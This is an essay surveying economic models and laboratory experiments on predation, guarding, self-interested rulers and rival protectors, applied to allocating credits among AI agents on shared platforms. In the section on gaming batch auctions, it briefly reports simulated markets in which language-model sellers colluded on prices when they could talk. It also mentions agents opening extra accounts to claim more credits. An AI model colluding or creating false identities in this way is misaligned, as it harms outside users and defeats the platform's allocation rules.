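Companies already negotiate access to copyrighted work. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. They propose that AI agents bargain for individual creators too, since agents could make small deals cheap enough to be worthwhile. They expect some agents to fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, so they want people and institutions to supervise them. They have not tested the proposal.

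Agents can already pay for resources as they use them. Aldridge describes x402, a standard under which a server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency and repeats the request. Other standards cover how agents reach tools and prove their identity. Aldridge notes that none of these standards determines who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. If a fixed price is too low, agents will again race to be first.

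### One user with many accounts

Dividing resources equally among accounts stops agents from competing through effort, but it gives them a reason to open extra accounts. If two agents with one account each share 100 credits, an agent that opens a second account gets 67 credits instead of 50, and a third account raises its share to 75. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. It is a form of taking, since the extra accounts produce nothing and their gains come from other users.

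An agent's share now equals its fraction of all the accounts, so this is the basic contest with accounts in place of effort. Suppose each agent's first account is free and every extra one takes effort worth 1 credit. Each agent ends up with 25 accounts and puts in effort worth 24 credits to get the same 50 credits as before. The company meant to set m at 0, but the agents have brought it back to 1 by opening extra accounts.

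A second account would bring in about 17 credits, so extra accounts stop being worthwhile when each takes more than that much worth of effort to get. A company can easily make extra accounts this hard for its own staff to get by tying each agent to an employee, but a service on the open internet may know only that an account has an email address.

Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness. If user B registers twice and makes honest requests from both accounts, B runs 2.4 tasks in total instead of 2, and user A runs 1.8 instead of 3. The proof that users cannot gain by lying covers lies about what their tasks need, but not lies about how many users there are.

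The London races show the value of knowing who is behind an account. Because of small random delays inside the exchange, a trader could in principle improve its chances of winning a race by sending the same order through several accounts. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that firms did this, and guessed that the exchange would have noticed easily.

### Who can afford the price

Charging for access removes most of the gain from extra accounts, since users pay for what they take however many accounts they have. But it favours users with more money. Suppose a team with a budget of 20 would spend all of it on tonight's last processing slot because a deadline depends on it. Another team, with a budget of 500, would pay 30 to finish a routine job early. The second team wins the auction, although the first needs the slot more.

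Within a company, managers can correct this by giving each team an equal budget of credits that can't be spent on anything else. But equal budgets bring back the two earlier problems. Users can gain by opening extra accounts if each account gets a budget, and by misreporting their needs if the market is small. Across the open internet, no one can equalise budgets.

Selling access may also concentrate it among a few buyers. Capponi and Zhu cite a separate study of Timeboost in which a few traders accounted for most use of the fast lane. If priority helps those traders earn more, they can outbid the others again.

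### The next thing to compete for

A rule that closes off one way of competing can make another more valuable. Ethereum gathers transactions into a batch every 12 seconds, but the trades within a batch take place one after another at changing prices, and a specialist called a block builder chooses the order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can buy first, let the purchase push up the price and then sell at a profit. Aldridge observes that this restores the rewards for going first that batch auctions were meant to remove. Batching works as Budish and colleagues intended only if every trade gets the same price and nobody can profit from arranging the order.

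Traders can game even a proper batch auction. When they want to buy more shares at the final price than are for sale, the exchange can divide the shares in proportion to order size. A trader who expects this has reason to order more than it wants, though it risks having to buy the full amount. Agents that negotiate can also agree among themselves on a price that harms outsiders. Aldridge cites simulated markets in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another.

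Reform can still help despite these problems. Speed races in London were decided by a few millionths of a second, and almost any substitute that leaves less to gain from a small lead would waste less. But the designer has to consider how agents will respond to the new rule, and the platform's owner has to want the change. Exchanges earn money by selling faster access, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* gives this as the reason established exchanges do not adopt batching. A Cato Institute article adds that the first American exchange to try batching would bear the cost of getting regulatory approval, and its competitors could then copy the design for free. Timeboost avoids the problem of lost revenue because the platform earns more from the auction than it did from the race.

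## The case against relying on an enforcer

Sceptics argue that any enforcer can itself profit from appropriation. Exchanges that sell faster access, for example, have little reason to end the race for speed. The guards or account controls that a state or platform uses to stop others from taking also let it take for itself. Because control over them is valuable, people spend effort on seizing it or winning over whoever has it.

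In *Make us a king*, Grossman builds Samuel's warning about kings into his producer-predator model by replacing the faithful enforcer with a ruler who maximises the consumption of a small ruling group.

### What a self-interested ruler takes

The ruler takes a fraction t of each producer's resources, X. Part of this goes into guarding and the rest into goods for the ruling group. G is still the amount of guarding per unit of production, so guarding uses G/(1 + G) of all resources. If nobody preys on the producers, each of them consumes (1 − t)X. The ruling group gets, per producer,

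E = (t − G/(1 + G)) · X.

The ruler cannot tax predators, so people can escape a heavy tax by becoming predators. They have no reason to do so as long as

G(1 + G)(1 − t) ≥ θ.

A higher tax lowers the left side, so the ruler has to make producers guard more, which limits how much the ruler can gain by taxing. The ruler still deters all predation, because predators pay no tax.

A ruler who taxes as much as this condition allows sets t = 1 − θ/(G(1 + G)). The ruling group's consumption is then X(G − θ)/(G(1 + G)), which is largest when

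G = θ + √(θ(1 + θ)).

At θ = 1, guarding takes 71% of all resources, compared with 50% under a faithful enforcer. The ruling group gets 17% and the producers keep 12%, about half what they would have in anarchy.

| Effectiveness of taking (θ) | Resources spent on guarding | Ruling group's consumption, per producer | Producer's consumption under the ruler | Producer's consumption in anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
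| 0.1 | 30% | 0.54X | 0.16X | 0.83X |
| 0.25 | 45% | 0.38X | 0.17X | 0.64X |
| 1 | 71% | 0.17X | 0.12X | 0.25X |
| 3 | 87% | 0.072X | 0.062X | 0.063X |
| 3.4 | 88% | 0.064X | 0.057X | 0.052X |

Total output per person is X/(1 + G) under the ruler and X/(1 + θ)² in anarchy. Given the G that the ruler chooses, output is higher under the ruler when θ(1 + θ) is above 1, or θ is above about 0.62. But the ruling group takes so much of the output that producers gain only when θ is above about 3.02. At that level, three quarters of the population would live by predation if there were no ruler.

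The ruler does the most harm where property is easiest to defend. When θ is small, predation is a poor alternative to honest work, so the option of turning to it hardly limits how much the ruler can tax. At θ = 0.1, people get 0.16X under the ruler, compared with 0.83X in anarchy.

These tax rates are implausibly high, never below 83%. Grossman attributes this to the model's assumption that people can avoid tax only by becoming predators. Real taxpayers can also work less or produce things the state cannot tax, and they may overthrow the ruler. Real states supply public goods other than protection. These differences would lower the thresholds, although the model also omits the cost of arming against other states. The exact figure of 3.02 therefore matters less than the gap between the two thresholds. Between 0.62 and 3.02, an enforcer raises output but leaves producers worse off.

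### Rival protectors

In Grossman's model, the ruler sets a tax rate and keeps to it. In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, Konrad and Skaperdas instead assume that a ruler takes whatever producers cannot defend. A promise to take less would not be credible, because nobody could enforce it.

Skaperdas starts from a case where anarchy leaves half the population robbing and output at a quarter of its potential. A single ruler can stop the robbery by hiring a fifth of the people as guards. The other four fifths produce, and output rises to 40% of potential. But producers still spend half their time protecting their output, now from the ruler. The ruler keeps the whole gain, so everyone else gets a quarter of potential output per person, as in anarchy.

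A ruler may be better at seizing output than the robbers were, so that a producer who guards for a fraction x of the day keeps only x² of the output. Producers then guard for two thirds of the day, and everyone except the ruler gets 0.15 instead of 0.25. The ruler's income rises only from 15% to 15.2% of potential output. The ruler still has no wish to give up the extra power, even though it cuts everyone else's income by two fifths. Konrad and Skaperdas add that if such a ruler also keeps an elite corps of more than a sixth of the population, output falls below its level in anarchy.

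A ruler's profits attract rivals. In Skaperdas's model, rulers hire warriors to compete for territory and the producers living on it. The table shows what his equations give if each ruler's share of the producers equals that ruler's share of the warriors (m = 1).

| Rulers | Producers | Robbers | Guards | Warriors | Output, as share of potential | Rulers' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
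| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% | none |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 57% | 0% | 14% | 29% | 29% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 52% | 0% | 13% | 35% | 26% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |

If anyone can become a ruler without using any resources, rivals keep entering until there are four, and their contest uses up everything that collective protection saved. Guards and warriors replace the robbers, and output returns to its level before collective protection.

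Competition between firms lowers prices because customers can switch to a cheaper firm. The producers in this model cannot move, and no court would hold a ruler to a promise of lower taxes. Rulers therefore compete by force, and producers get 0.25 in every row of the table.

States can trap one another in a similar way. The Israelites also wanted a king to "fight our battles", and Grossman accepts that a society whose neighbours have states is safer with one of its own. But once every society has a state, they all spend more on fighting each other. He argues that if states did nothing else, the average citizen would be worse off than in a world without them.

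Konrad and Skaperdas find that producers do best when they govern themselves, because no ruler takes the gains from their common protection. In the earlier example of voluntary protection, each member of a group of four consumed 0.31. But such groups have to stay small, and if two warlords are also competing for territory, the members must spend half their resources on defence against them to remain independent. By the same equations, their consumption then falls to about 0.09, below the 0.25 they could have had under a warlord.

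Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which self-government survived alongside such rulers, but they tried only particular formulas and do not rule it out. Skaperdas suggests that self-government may last where the group is unusually productive, as the late medieval Italian city-states were, or where extra warriors gain little extra territory.

### Leaving the guarding to owners

Rulers may prefer to tax people without protecting them if they can. Grossman's ruler pays for deterrence because deterrence keeps people producing. But if owners already guard their property, a government can collect taxes and leave the guarding to them.

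Mendoza (2015), in *The protection of private property*, models this choice and identifies three conditions that make a government more likely to free-ride on private guarding. The first is that thieves are bad at stealing private property, which makes sense because private locks are then more effective. The second is an inefficient tax system, which presumably leaves the government with little of the extra output that better protection would bring. The third is that thieves are good at stealing government property, since a government that spends more to protect its revenue gains less from collecting it.

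When a government leaves guarding to owners, they again guard too little, which is the problem that was supposed to justify an enforcer. According to Grossman, Mendoza argued in an earlier manuscript that the conditions for free-riding hold in some countries. On an agent platform, the equivalent would be an operator that charges for every job but leaves users to build their own defences against takeovers.

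### Racing for a title

An enforcer that protects property has to decide who owns it. One simple rule is to recognise whoever took possession first, but the prospect of secure ownership then gives people a reason to rush to take possession before others do.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* gives an example based on a model by the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's tools and labour earn 200 a year in the East. On an unoccupied plot in the West they would earn 200 in some future year, then 210, 220 and so on. Before that year they would earn less in the West, so the farmer should stay in the East until then. But if the first arrival gets the plot for good, the farmer does better to go a year early and lose 10 to secure all the later gains. Someone else will then go two years early, and so on.

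At an interest rate of 10%, settlement happens ten years too soon. The gains from farming the plot and the losses from the ten early years are each worth 1,100, valued in the year when the move should have taken place. The race to settle has therefore used up the entire value of the new land, even though nobody in this example fights or steals.

Haddock's remedy is for the state to claim unoccupied land and sell it before anyone moves there. Buyers would own their plots without having to live on them, so they could wait to move. The United States sold much of its interior land this way, although squatters sometimes persuaded politicians to grant them titles. The Native Americans who were there first got no such protection, because the law did not recognise them as owners. Haddock takes this as evidence that first possession counts only if someone with enough power recognises it.

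This remedy requires the state to know in advance what will be valuable. Nobody can sell the rights to an invention that nobody can yet describe, and Haddock accepts a limited form of first possession for patents and copyrights. He also thinks the state should usually respect established titles, even if a wasteful race created them, because taking them away would not recover the wasted resources.

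A platform could start such a race by announcing that it will allocate next year's credits to agents in proportion to their use this year. Agents would then run pointless jobs to get a larger allocation. Auctioning next year's credits would avoid this but favour users with more money.

### Persuading the enforcer

People also compete for an enforcer's decisions. In a lawsuit over who owns a claim, each side hires lawyers to counter the other's lawyers. Companies that lobby over a regulation do much the same with experts and publicity. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Persuasion as a contest*, derive contest success functions from the way an audience updates its beliefs when the two sides present evidence. Their later *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* gives a version with three influences on the outcome. In its simplest form, side 1 wins with probability

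πψg₁/(πψg₁ + (1 − π)(1 − ψ)g₂).

Here g₁ and g₂ are the amounts the two sides spend, and π measures how far the decision-maker leans towards side 1 at the outset. If side 1 is in the right, ψ measures how much that helps it produce convincing evidence. When π and ψ are both 1/2, the decision-maker starts out neutral and being in the right gives no advantage, so this is the basic contest, in which each side spends 25 over a claim worth 100.

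Suppose the judge is neutral and the rightful owner has the better evidence, with ψ = 0.8. If each side spends the amount that is best for it, both spend 16 and the owner wins four times in five. The owner's expected gain after legal costs is 64, compared with 25 in the basic contest. A competent court is therefore much better than a fight, although the two sides still spend about a third of the claim's value.

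If the judge leans just as strongly towards the other side (π = 0.2), the owner's advantage disappears. Each side again spends 25, and the owner wins only half the time. With a neutral judge, the owner also wins only half the time if they can afford just a quarter of what the rival spends.

*Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) models persuasion as a contest whose outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' efforts. Here too, rent dissipation is only partial, meaning that those efforts use up only part of the prize's value.

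A decision-maker can become biased without taking bribes. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite studies of regulators who came to share the outlook of the banks or drug companies they supervised, and expect this problem to matter even more in AI regulation. They also cite an estimate that persuasion made up as much as 30% of American GDP in 2012. That figure uses a broad definition of persuasion and includes useful activity, such as lawsuits, which can uncover the truth and make property more secure, so it does not measure how much people waste on winning over enforcers.

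### Restraining the enforcer

Skaperdas and Vaidya doubt the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a "stationary bandit" who expects to rule for a long time will protect subjects and tax them moderately, because their prosperity brings in more revenue later. Fear of being overthrown makes rulers think short-term, and prosperity can threaten them, since rich merchants may demand a share of power. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for three decades, boasted to Rwanda's president that he had never built a road, because rebels could use roads to reach the capital. Even a patient ruler cannot bind a successor. A review of twentieth-century dictatorships found that dictators hoping to found dynasties were the most predatory.

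Skaperdas and Vaidya put more trust in institutions that divide the enforcer's power. Premodern states typically spent less than 5% of GDP. Modern states spend far more and could take far more, yet the richer ones often give owners enough security to borrow against their land for decades. Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute this partly to legislatures that must approve taxes and to independent courts, which allow people to settle conflicts without fighting. England's Parliament took most of the seventeenth century to establish even the beginnings of an effective check on the Crown.

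They also stress rule-bound administration. Officials with secure jobs, adequate pay and little discretion have less reason to favour whoever is in power and less opportunity to sell decisions. The United States did not have such a civil service until the late nineteenth century. Before then, nearly all federal employees were presidential appointees.

The historical evidence can't easily separate the effect of these institutions from that of wealth, which also pays for better courts and officials. But it counts against the view that an enforcer strong enough to protect property will inevitably seize it.

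Rival centres of power can also agree to limit what they fight over. In late medieval Genoa, after decades of fighting, the main clans jointly paid for an outside official, the *podestà*. They hired a new one every year and gave him too little power to help one clan defeat the others. This seems to have kept the peace for some decades.

Skaperdas models agreements among rulers by letting them divide part of the territory equally, regardless of how many warriors each has. If four rulers divide half the territory this way, warriors fall from 37.5% to 23% of the population, and producers rise from 50% to 62%. But the rulers keep the gain and producers still get 0.25, because peace among rulers does not limit what each ruler takes from his own subjects.

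Producers' ability to leave limits how much the ruler can take. Suppose that in Grossman's model with θ = 1, producers could move elsewhere and consume 0.3X. To keep them from moving, the ruler would have to let them consume that much, which is more than twice what they get when they cannot move and more than the 0.25X they would have in anarchy. Guarding would fall from 71% to 58% of resources, because better-off producers are less tempted to become predators. The ruling group would still get the remaining 12%, so it would have reason to keep ruling.

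Rival enforcers therefore help mainly when people can move between them. Konrad and Skaperdas note that states today often compete for mobile people and businesses by offering lower taxes and better services. They consider this unusual, since for most of history peasants either were tied to the land or had nowhere better to go.

### A platform that competes with its users

The company in the midnight example has no agent of its own. If it did, it could give that agent credits before the others, or study the other agents' requests and copy their most profitable services. It might also have less reason for restraint than Grossman's ruler, who loses tax revenue when producers leave, since a platform that competes with its users may gain from driving them out.

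Meta's messaging service WhatsApp is a recent example. Meta, which has its own assistant, Meta AI, introduced a policy that blocked other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February, according to its press release *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta then let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered that the fee had a similar effect to the ban, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*.

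On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for the rest of the investigation. Meta had five working days to comply and said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026). The Commission had found only that Meta's conduct "at first sight" broke competition rules, so the order did not settle the case.

The case shows how checks and balances could work for an agent platform. Someone other than the platform's owner must be able to overrule its decisions about access. An internal appeals team would help little if it answered to the managers who run the company's own agents. An outside regulator is more independent but may be slow. The Commission's order came six months after it opened the investigation, and a small AI company might not survive that long without access to its customers.

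Rule-bound administration would mean applying the same published limits, fees and penalties to the company's own agents as to everyone else's. The company would have to announce changes in advance, and it should not tie the pay of enforcement staff to how well its own agents do. This would make favouritism easier to see, but it would not prevent a rule that treats everyone alike and still suits the company, such as a high access fee, which the company's own agents pay to the company itself.

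Users can credibly threaten to leave a platform only if they can take their agents' records, reputation and unused credits to another one. Even then, an agent that depends on reaching people through one messaging service cannot easily leave while those people stay. If users are stuck, rival platforms may spend their money on capturing them through exclusive contracts, much as the warlords spent theirs on warriors.

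Several companies that depend on the same platform could follow Genoa's example and jointly hire an outside operator on a short contract. The operator would have authority over access but no agents of its own. The platform's owner would have to give up some control, and it has little reason to do so unless users can leave or a regulator requires it.

Both sides will use lawyers and lobbyists to influence a regulator that has the power to enforce its decisions. Reliable access logs, open to outside auditors, would make it easier to prove who was in the right. In the persuasion model, raising ψ from 0.8 to 0.95 with a neutral judge cuts each side's spending from 16 to about 5 and raises the rightful side's chance of winning from 80% to 95%.

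## Does protection stop taking in laboratory experiments with people?

Hobbesians think order requires an enforcer, while advocates of private defence and of self-organisation expect it to emerge without one. It is hard to tell from history who is right, because countries with strong courts also differ from others in many ways. In a laboratory, economists can set how effective taking is, add or remove an enforcer, and pay people according to what they produce, keep and steal. The participants are mostly students who meet for an hour or two and earn a few tens of dollars. Their behaviour is good evidence on whether incentives work as the models assume, but weaker evidence on how a whole society would turn out.

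### An enforcer on the producers' side

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested Grossman's producer-predator model with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In every round, each of ten players chose to be a producer or a predator, and producers chose how much of their time to spend guarding, in steps of 10%. The instructions used neutral words, calling predators "Type A" players and guarding "Action 1". Each session lasted 30 rounds. Three sessions had no enforcer. In three others, an eleventh person, the agent, first announced how much every producer had to guard, and the ten players then chose their types.

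Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4, which makes taking very effective. Without an agent, theory then predicts seven predators among the ten players and 70% guarding. (The formula θ/(1 + θ) gives 77% for both, but ten players and steps of 10% can only approximate that.) With an agent, theory predicts that the agent will demand 80% guarding and that everybody will then produce.

The step from 70% to 80% matters because it makes preying alone less profitable than producing. If producers guarded for 70% of their time, a lone predator would earn $2.26 in a round and a producer $1.80. At 80%, the predator would earn $0.93 and the producer $1.20.

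The table gives averages for the last ten rounds of each session.

| Session | Guarding | Predators out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agent, predicted | 70% | 7 |
| Session 1 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Session 2 | 29% | 8.5 |
| Session 3 | 68% | 6.8 |
| With an agent, predicted | 80% | 0 |
| Session 1 | 79% | 0.4 |
| Session 2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| Session 3 | 78% | 1.2 |

On average across the three sessions with an agent, 0.57 players preyed in these rounds and producers spent 79% of their time guarding. Without an agent, an average of 7.5 players preyed and producers spent 56% of their time guarding.

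The agents took about ten rounds on average to discover that 80% worked, and the number of predators then fell sharply. All three later tried cutting guarding to 70%, eight times in all. They said in interviews that they had hoped everyone would keep producing so they could lower guarding further. With no guarding and no predators, each person would have earned $6 a round. After each cut, four to eight players switched to preying. As Grossman's model predicts, producers had to keep guarding even when almost nobody was attacking them.

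Participants earned an average of $28.60 without an agent and $34.95 with one. These totals include the early rounds, when the agents were still experimenting. The gap was much wider in the last ten rounds, when participants earned about $0.59 each per round without an agent and $1.16 with one.

In three rounds without an agent, nobody produced anything. Two of these were in the second session, where producers guarded far too little and no one stuck to producing. The other was the opening round of the third session. Yet players in the second session together earned about 15% more in the last ten rounds than theory predicts, because the few who produced spent most of their time producing, even though predators took nearly everything they made.

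Producers had little reason to get their guarding exactly right, since it affected their earnings much less than their choice of role did. With seven others preying, a producer earned 34 cents when producers guarded for half their time and 41 cents when they guarded for 70%. A player who joined the predators when producers guarded for only half their time earned 70 cents.

The agent in this experiment earned the same as a producer, so had nothing to gain from demanding more guarding than deterrence required. Duffy and Kim therefore tested Grossman's faithful enforcer, not his self-interested king. They mention an agent who maximises his own welfare as a possibility for later research.

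The agent also moved first, so players who had one saw the level of guarding before deciding whether to prey, whereas players without one made all their choices at once. Private defenders rely on moving first too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compulsion from that of a visible commitment. A θ of 3.4 is also far above 1/2, the limit for full deterrence by a single owner who moves first, so private defence would have struggled here in any case.

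### Owners on their own

Carter and Anderton tested private defence under much more favourable conditions. Their participants alternated between the roles of owner and potential predator, and each owner met each predator once. The owner moved first, dividing resources between production and guarding. The other player saw this choice and then divided resources between production and predation.

As taking becomes more effective, the predator-prey model predicts no predation at first, then full predation, then partial predation. In the working-paper version of *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, Anderton and Carter (1997) report that behaviour moved clearly towards these predictions over eight periods, mostly in the first few.

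This is the best laboratory evidence for private deterrence, since owners had neither an enforcer nor a continuing relationship to rely on. But each encounter involved only two people, so the owner got the whole benefit of guarding and a deterred predator could not turn to another target.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, also studied pairs, in 24 experiments with 279 people. Each player divided resources between production and a single kind of fighting effort that served as both attack and defence. According to Duffy and Kim, players produced less when the technology of conflict favoured appropriation. Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, also report that conflict intensified as decisiveness, m, increased. This supports the case for allocation rules under which a small lead in effort brings only a small gain.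 Partners who stayed together also cooperated more than people paired at random, as the theory of repeated dealings suggests.

In some of these experiments, the poorer player ended up closer to the richer one in income than in starting resources. *The Paradox of Power* (2008), a later chapter by the same three economists, explains that poorer contenders have reason to put relatively more into fighting. The richer side pulls further ahead only if fighting is decisive enough.

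Bruner and Oxoby then tested directly whether more effective guarding reduces taking. They recruited 58 people at the University of Calgary, who played 20 periods with partners drawn at random. Each player had ten laboratory dollars per period to divide among production, guarding, taking and immediate consumption. A unit of guarding was worth either two or four units of taking, so θ was 0.5 or 0.25. Everyone chose at the same time, so no one could deter taking by moving first.

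The observed figures below average over two levels of productivity.

| Effectiveness of taking (θ) | | Taking | Guarding | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Predicted | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Observed | 27% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.25 | Predicted | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 0.25 | Observed | 16% | 24% | 59% |

When guarding became more effective (θ of 0.25 instead of 0.5), taking fell by about two fifths, and almost all the effort saved went into production. The model predicted that guarding would fall too, but it stayed level or rose slightly. At the average levels of effort, an owner kept about 61% of output when θ was 0.5, compared with a predicted 67%, and 86% when θ was 0.25, compared with a predicted 80%. Owners at the lower θ had more security than predicted and gave up production to get it.

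Bruner and Oxoby suggest that takers respond immediately to better protection, while owners remain suspicious and keep guarding. If so, guarding should decline as owners get used to being safe. Their experiment could not show this decline because it randomly assigned each participant a new combination of θ and productivity in each period, so conditions never stayed the same long enough for owners to learn that attacks had become rarer.

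Whatever players put into production was multiplied by either 3 or 5, depending on the productivity level. In theory, this should not affect how people divide their effort, just as the size of the pool does not in Grossman's common-pool model. The results mostly matched this prediction. The only clear change came when θ was 0.25, where the share of resources put into production rose from 57% to 61%. Higher productivity did little to stop people from stealing, even though making theft harder had a large effect.

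### Agreeing to stop

Some people in the Pittsburgh experiment produced even when they expected to earn more by preying. Duffy and Kim asked everyone to forecast what the others would do. In the sessions without an agent, players who chose to prey picked the role that was more profitable under their own forecasts between 82% and 98% of the time, compared with only 12% to 49% for players who chose to produce. Some of the producers may have misread the payoff table, and others may have disliked taking, although the wording was neutral and they had little reason to see it as theft. Players could not talk to each other, so even if they shared a reluctance to take, they could not agree to refrain from it.

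In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) ran twelve six-person sessions with 72 undergraduates at George Mason University. Each player started with 19 to 29 units, depending on the result of a short quiz. A unit earned money every second unless its owner switched it to attack or defence. An attacker's chance of success equalled their share of the attack and defence units involved, as in the basic contest. Players could see each other's holdings, exchange messages freely and send gifts, but nobody could enforce a promise.

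In half of the sessions, players could also form groups. Members automatically shared their defence units and could lend one another attack units. Smith and colleagues wanted to test the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people without a state would form protective associations, and that one association would eventually absorb the others in its area.

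Over the 40 minutes of play, an average of 27.7% of all units were earning money in the sessions with groups, compared with 35.1% in the sessions without them. The difference was not statistically significant. The average participant earned $14.50, although a player with 24 units could have earned about $44 if all the players had left each other alone.

Smith and colleagues suggest that groups may even have made conflict worse. The averages are weak evidence of this, because two very peaceful sessions raised the figure for players without groups. The medians are in the opposite order, at 25% for sessions with groups and 18% for those without. The messages are stronger evidence. Players who could form groups used the words "they" and "them" about ten times per session, compared with about twice in the other sessions. Players who could form groups were also less likely to discuss the common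 problem. In all six sessions without groups, someone proposed that everyone stop fighting, but this happened in only half of the sessions with groups. Still, people who have joined rival groups need a word for the other side, so frequent use of "they" does not prove hostility.

No single group reliably took over, contrary to Nozick's prediction. In one session all six players belonged to the same group for a while, but the attacks continued at the same rate and the group broke up. Members could still rob one another, and a group could not expel anyone. The groups therefore lacked the penalties and control over membership that Ostrom found in lasting systems, so their failure is weak evidence about systems that have both.

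Players agreed to stop fighting in four of the twelve sessions, two with groups and two without. In the most successful one, a player proposed an agreement early on, and the players had stopped fighting before a third of the time was up. Someone later stole one unit, and the victim immediately took one back. No one stole after that, and players spent much of the remaining time returning what they had taken earlier. In another session, a player proposed that everyone should steal from anyone who got greedy. The threat of such retaliation supports restraint in repeated games.

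In one session, agreement failed because one player would not commit and kept taking, though the others were ready to sign up. The others discussed a pact without that player but could not protect it. A common enforcer or a rule that let them exclude the offender could have solved their problem.

Talking did not bring peace on average. Smith and colleagues compared their six sessions without groups to eight that Powell and Wilson had run in 2008, when players could neither chat nor send gifts. Efficiency did not differ significantly, though a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The best and worst of the fourteen sessions both allowed chat. A persuasive player who speaks up early can apparently make a great difference, but not every session will have one.

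Participants from different countries also differ in how readily they steal in the laboratory. In *Security of Property as a Public Good*, Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012) compared participants in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries where people trust one another more, or feel safer, were more likely to abstain from theft at the start, and they devoted more resources to production. The security of property also varied with the institutions in the experiment. The national differences fit the suggestion by Garfinkel and colleagues that a peaceful history lowers β, but five countries are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of other differences between them.

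### Protectors who work for themselves

In *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson dropped the assumption that the enforcer is faithful. They ran ten sessions of twelve undergraduates, 120 in all. In each session, the four best players of a simple counting game became "castles" and the other eight became "people". A person could produce 10 cents every five seconds, but only if a castle invested 2 cents.

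A castle could hold a person captive and take at most 4 cents out of 10 by force. Taking that much destroyed another 5.1 cents and left the captive with 0.9. The castle could instead free the person and accept voluntary payments, which destroyed nothing, but a free person could leave for another castle. A castle could also pay 24 cents to fire a cannonball at a rival to free the rival's people, or pay for a shield that gave each of its own people a 50% chance of staying during an attack.

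In half the sessions, each castle had room for three people, so eight people had twelve places to choose from. In the others, each castle had room for only one, so half the people were always without work.

| | Twelve places | Four places |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that free people paid to castles (second half) | 37% | 72% |
| Potential income lost to fighting between castles | 12% | 1% |
| Potential income lost to seizure by force | 13% | 8% |
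| Efficiency (share of potential income that players earned) | 72% | 91% |

When places were plentiful, castles had to offer good terms to keep their people. One captive persuaded a rival castle to attack the captor. The attack failed, but the captive then used the threat of further trouble to get better pay. When places were scarce, people outbid one another with promises of larger payments, and a castle could throw out anyone who demanded too much. Castles held people captive about 9% of the time when places were scarce, compared with 32% when they were plentiful, although Rogers and colleagues had expected scarcity to make castles use force more often.

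The players running the castles never agreed on what to charge. They fired about 27 cannonballs per session when they had twelve places, compared with fewer than two when they had no room for extra people. The fighting did not decrease in the second half. Like the rival rulers in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, they wasted resources on fighting one another, but here the people gained from the rivalry because they could move.

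The higher efficiency with four places is misleading as a measure of welfare. Twelve places allowed twice as much production, and participants earned $15.19 on average, compared with $9.21 with four. The people benefited because all eight could work and those who were free kept a larger share of their output.

The castles also differed from Grossman's ruler because they did not protect producers from outside thieves. The only raiders were other castles. Production required a castle's investment in every session, so the experiment cannot show whether a self-interested protector is better than none.

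Power may also concentrate when its holders can reward their supporters. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment on this kind of patronage, in which six players competed for prizes. When patronage was possible, the top-ranked player won almost half of the prizes and the bottom-ranked player won 2%. Without patronage, their shares were 20% and 13%. Even with patronage, inequality was less extreme than theory had predicted.

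### Telling the positions apart

Each position has support from experiments whose conditions favored it. Private owners deterred attackers in two-person experiments where the owners could move first. Some groups made peace when their members could talk and watch one another. An agent with no interest of its own nearly eliminated predation where taking was so effective that owners had little hope of stopping it alone. Comparing these results cannot settle the disagreement, because the experiments differ in group size, θ, the order of moves and whether people could talk.

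A better test would keep Duffy and Kim's groups of ten and change only who sets the level of guarding, and with what authority. To test private defence, each producer would publicly fix a level of guarding that protected only their own output. Everyone would then decide whether to prey, and predators would choose their targets. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, everyone's payoff depended on the producers' average guarding, so a producer who guarded less got only a fraction of the time saved. This weakened the temptation to leave deterrence to others, and that temptation is the main reason for having an enforcer in Grossman's model.

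The test of self-organisation let players contribute to common protection before choosing how to spend their remaining resources. Boyce and Bruner (2009) use a model in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* to show why the order matters. If people decide on contributions, production and fighting at the same time, they contribute nothing, because common protection also makes it harder for them to steal. If they commit their contributions first, they may provide some protection, as long as production is valuable enough relative to group size.

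Duffy and Kim themselves propose another version, in which the agent would recommend a level of guarding but could not impose it. If players followed the recommendation and predation stopped, they would have needed only a way to coordinate. If producers ignored it and predators returned, the agent's power to compel would be what stops predation.

The agent with that power should sometimes earn what producers earn and sometimes keep whatever tax is left after paying for guarding. θ = 3.4 is a bad choice because Grossman's equations then leave producers only about a tenth better off under a self-interested ruler than in anarchy, a difference too small to detect in a few sessions. At θ = 1, the equations predict that a faithful agent doubles what producers consume in anarchy and a self-interested one roughly halves it.

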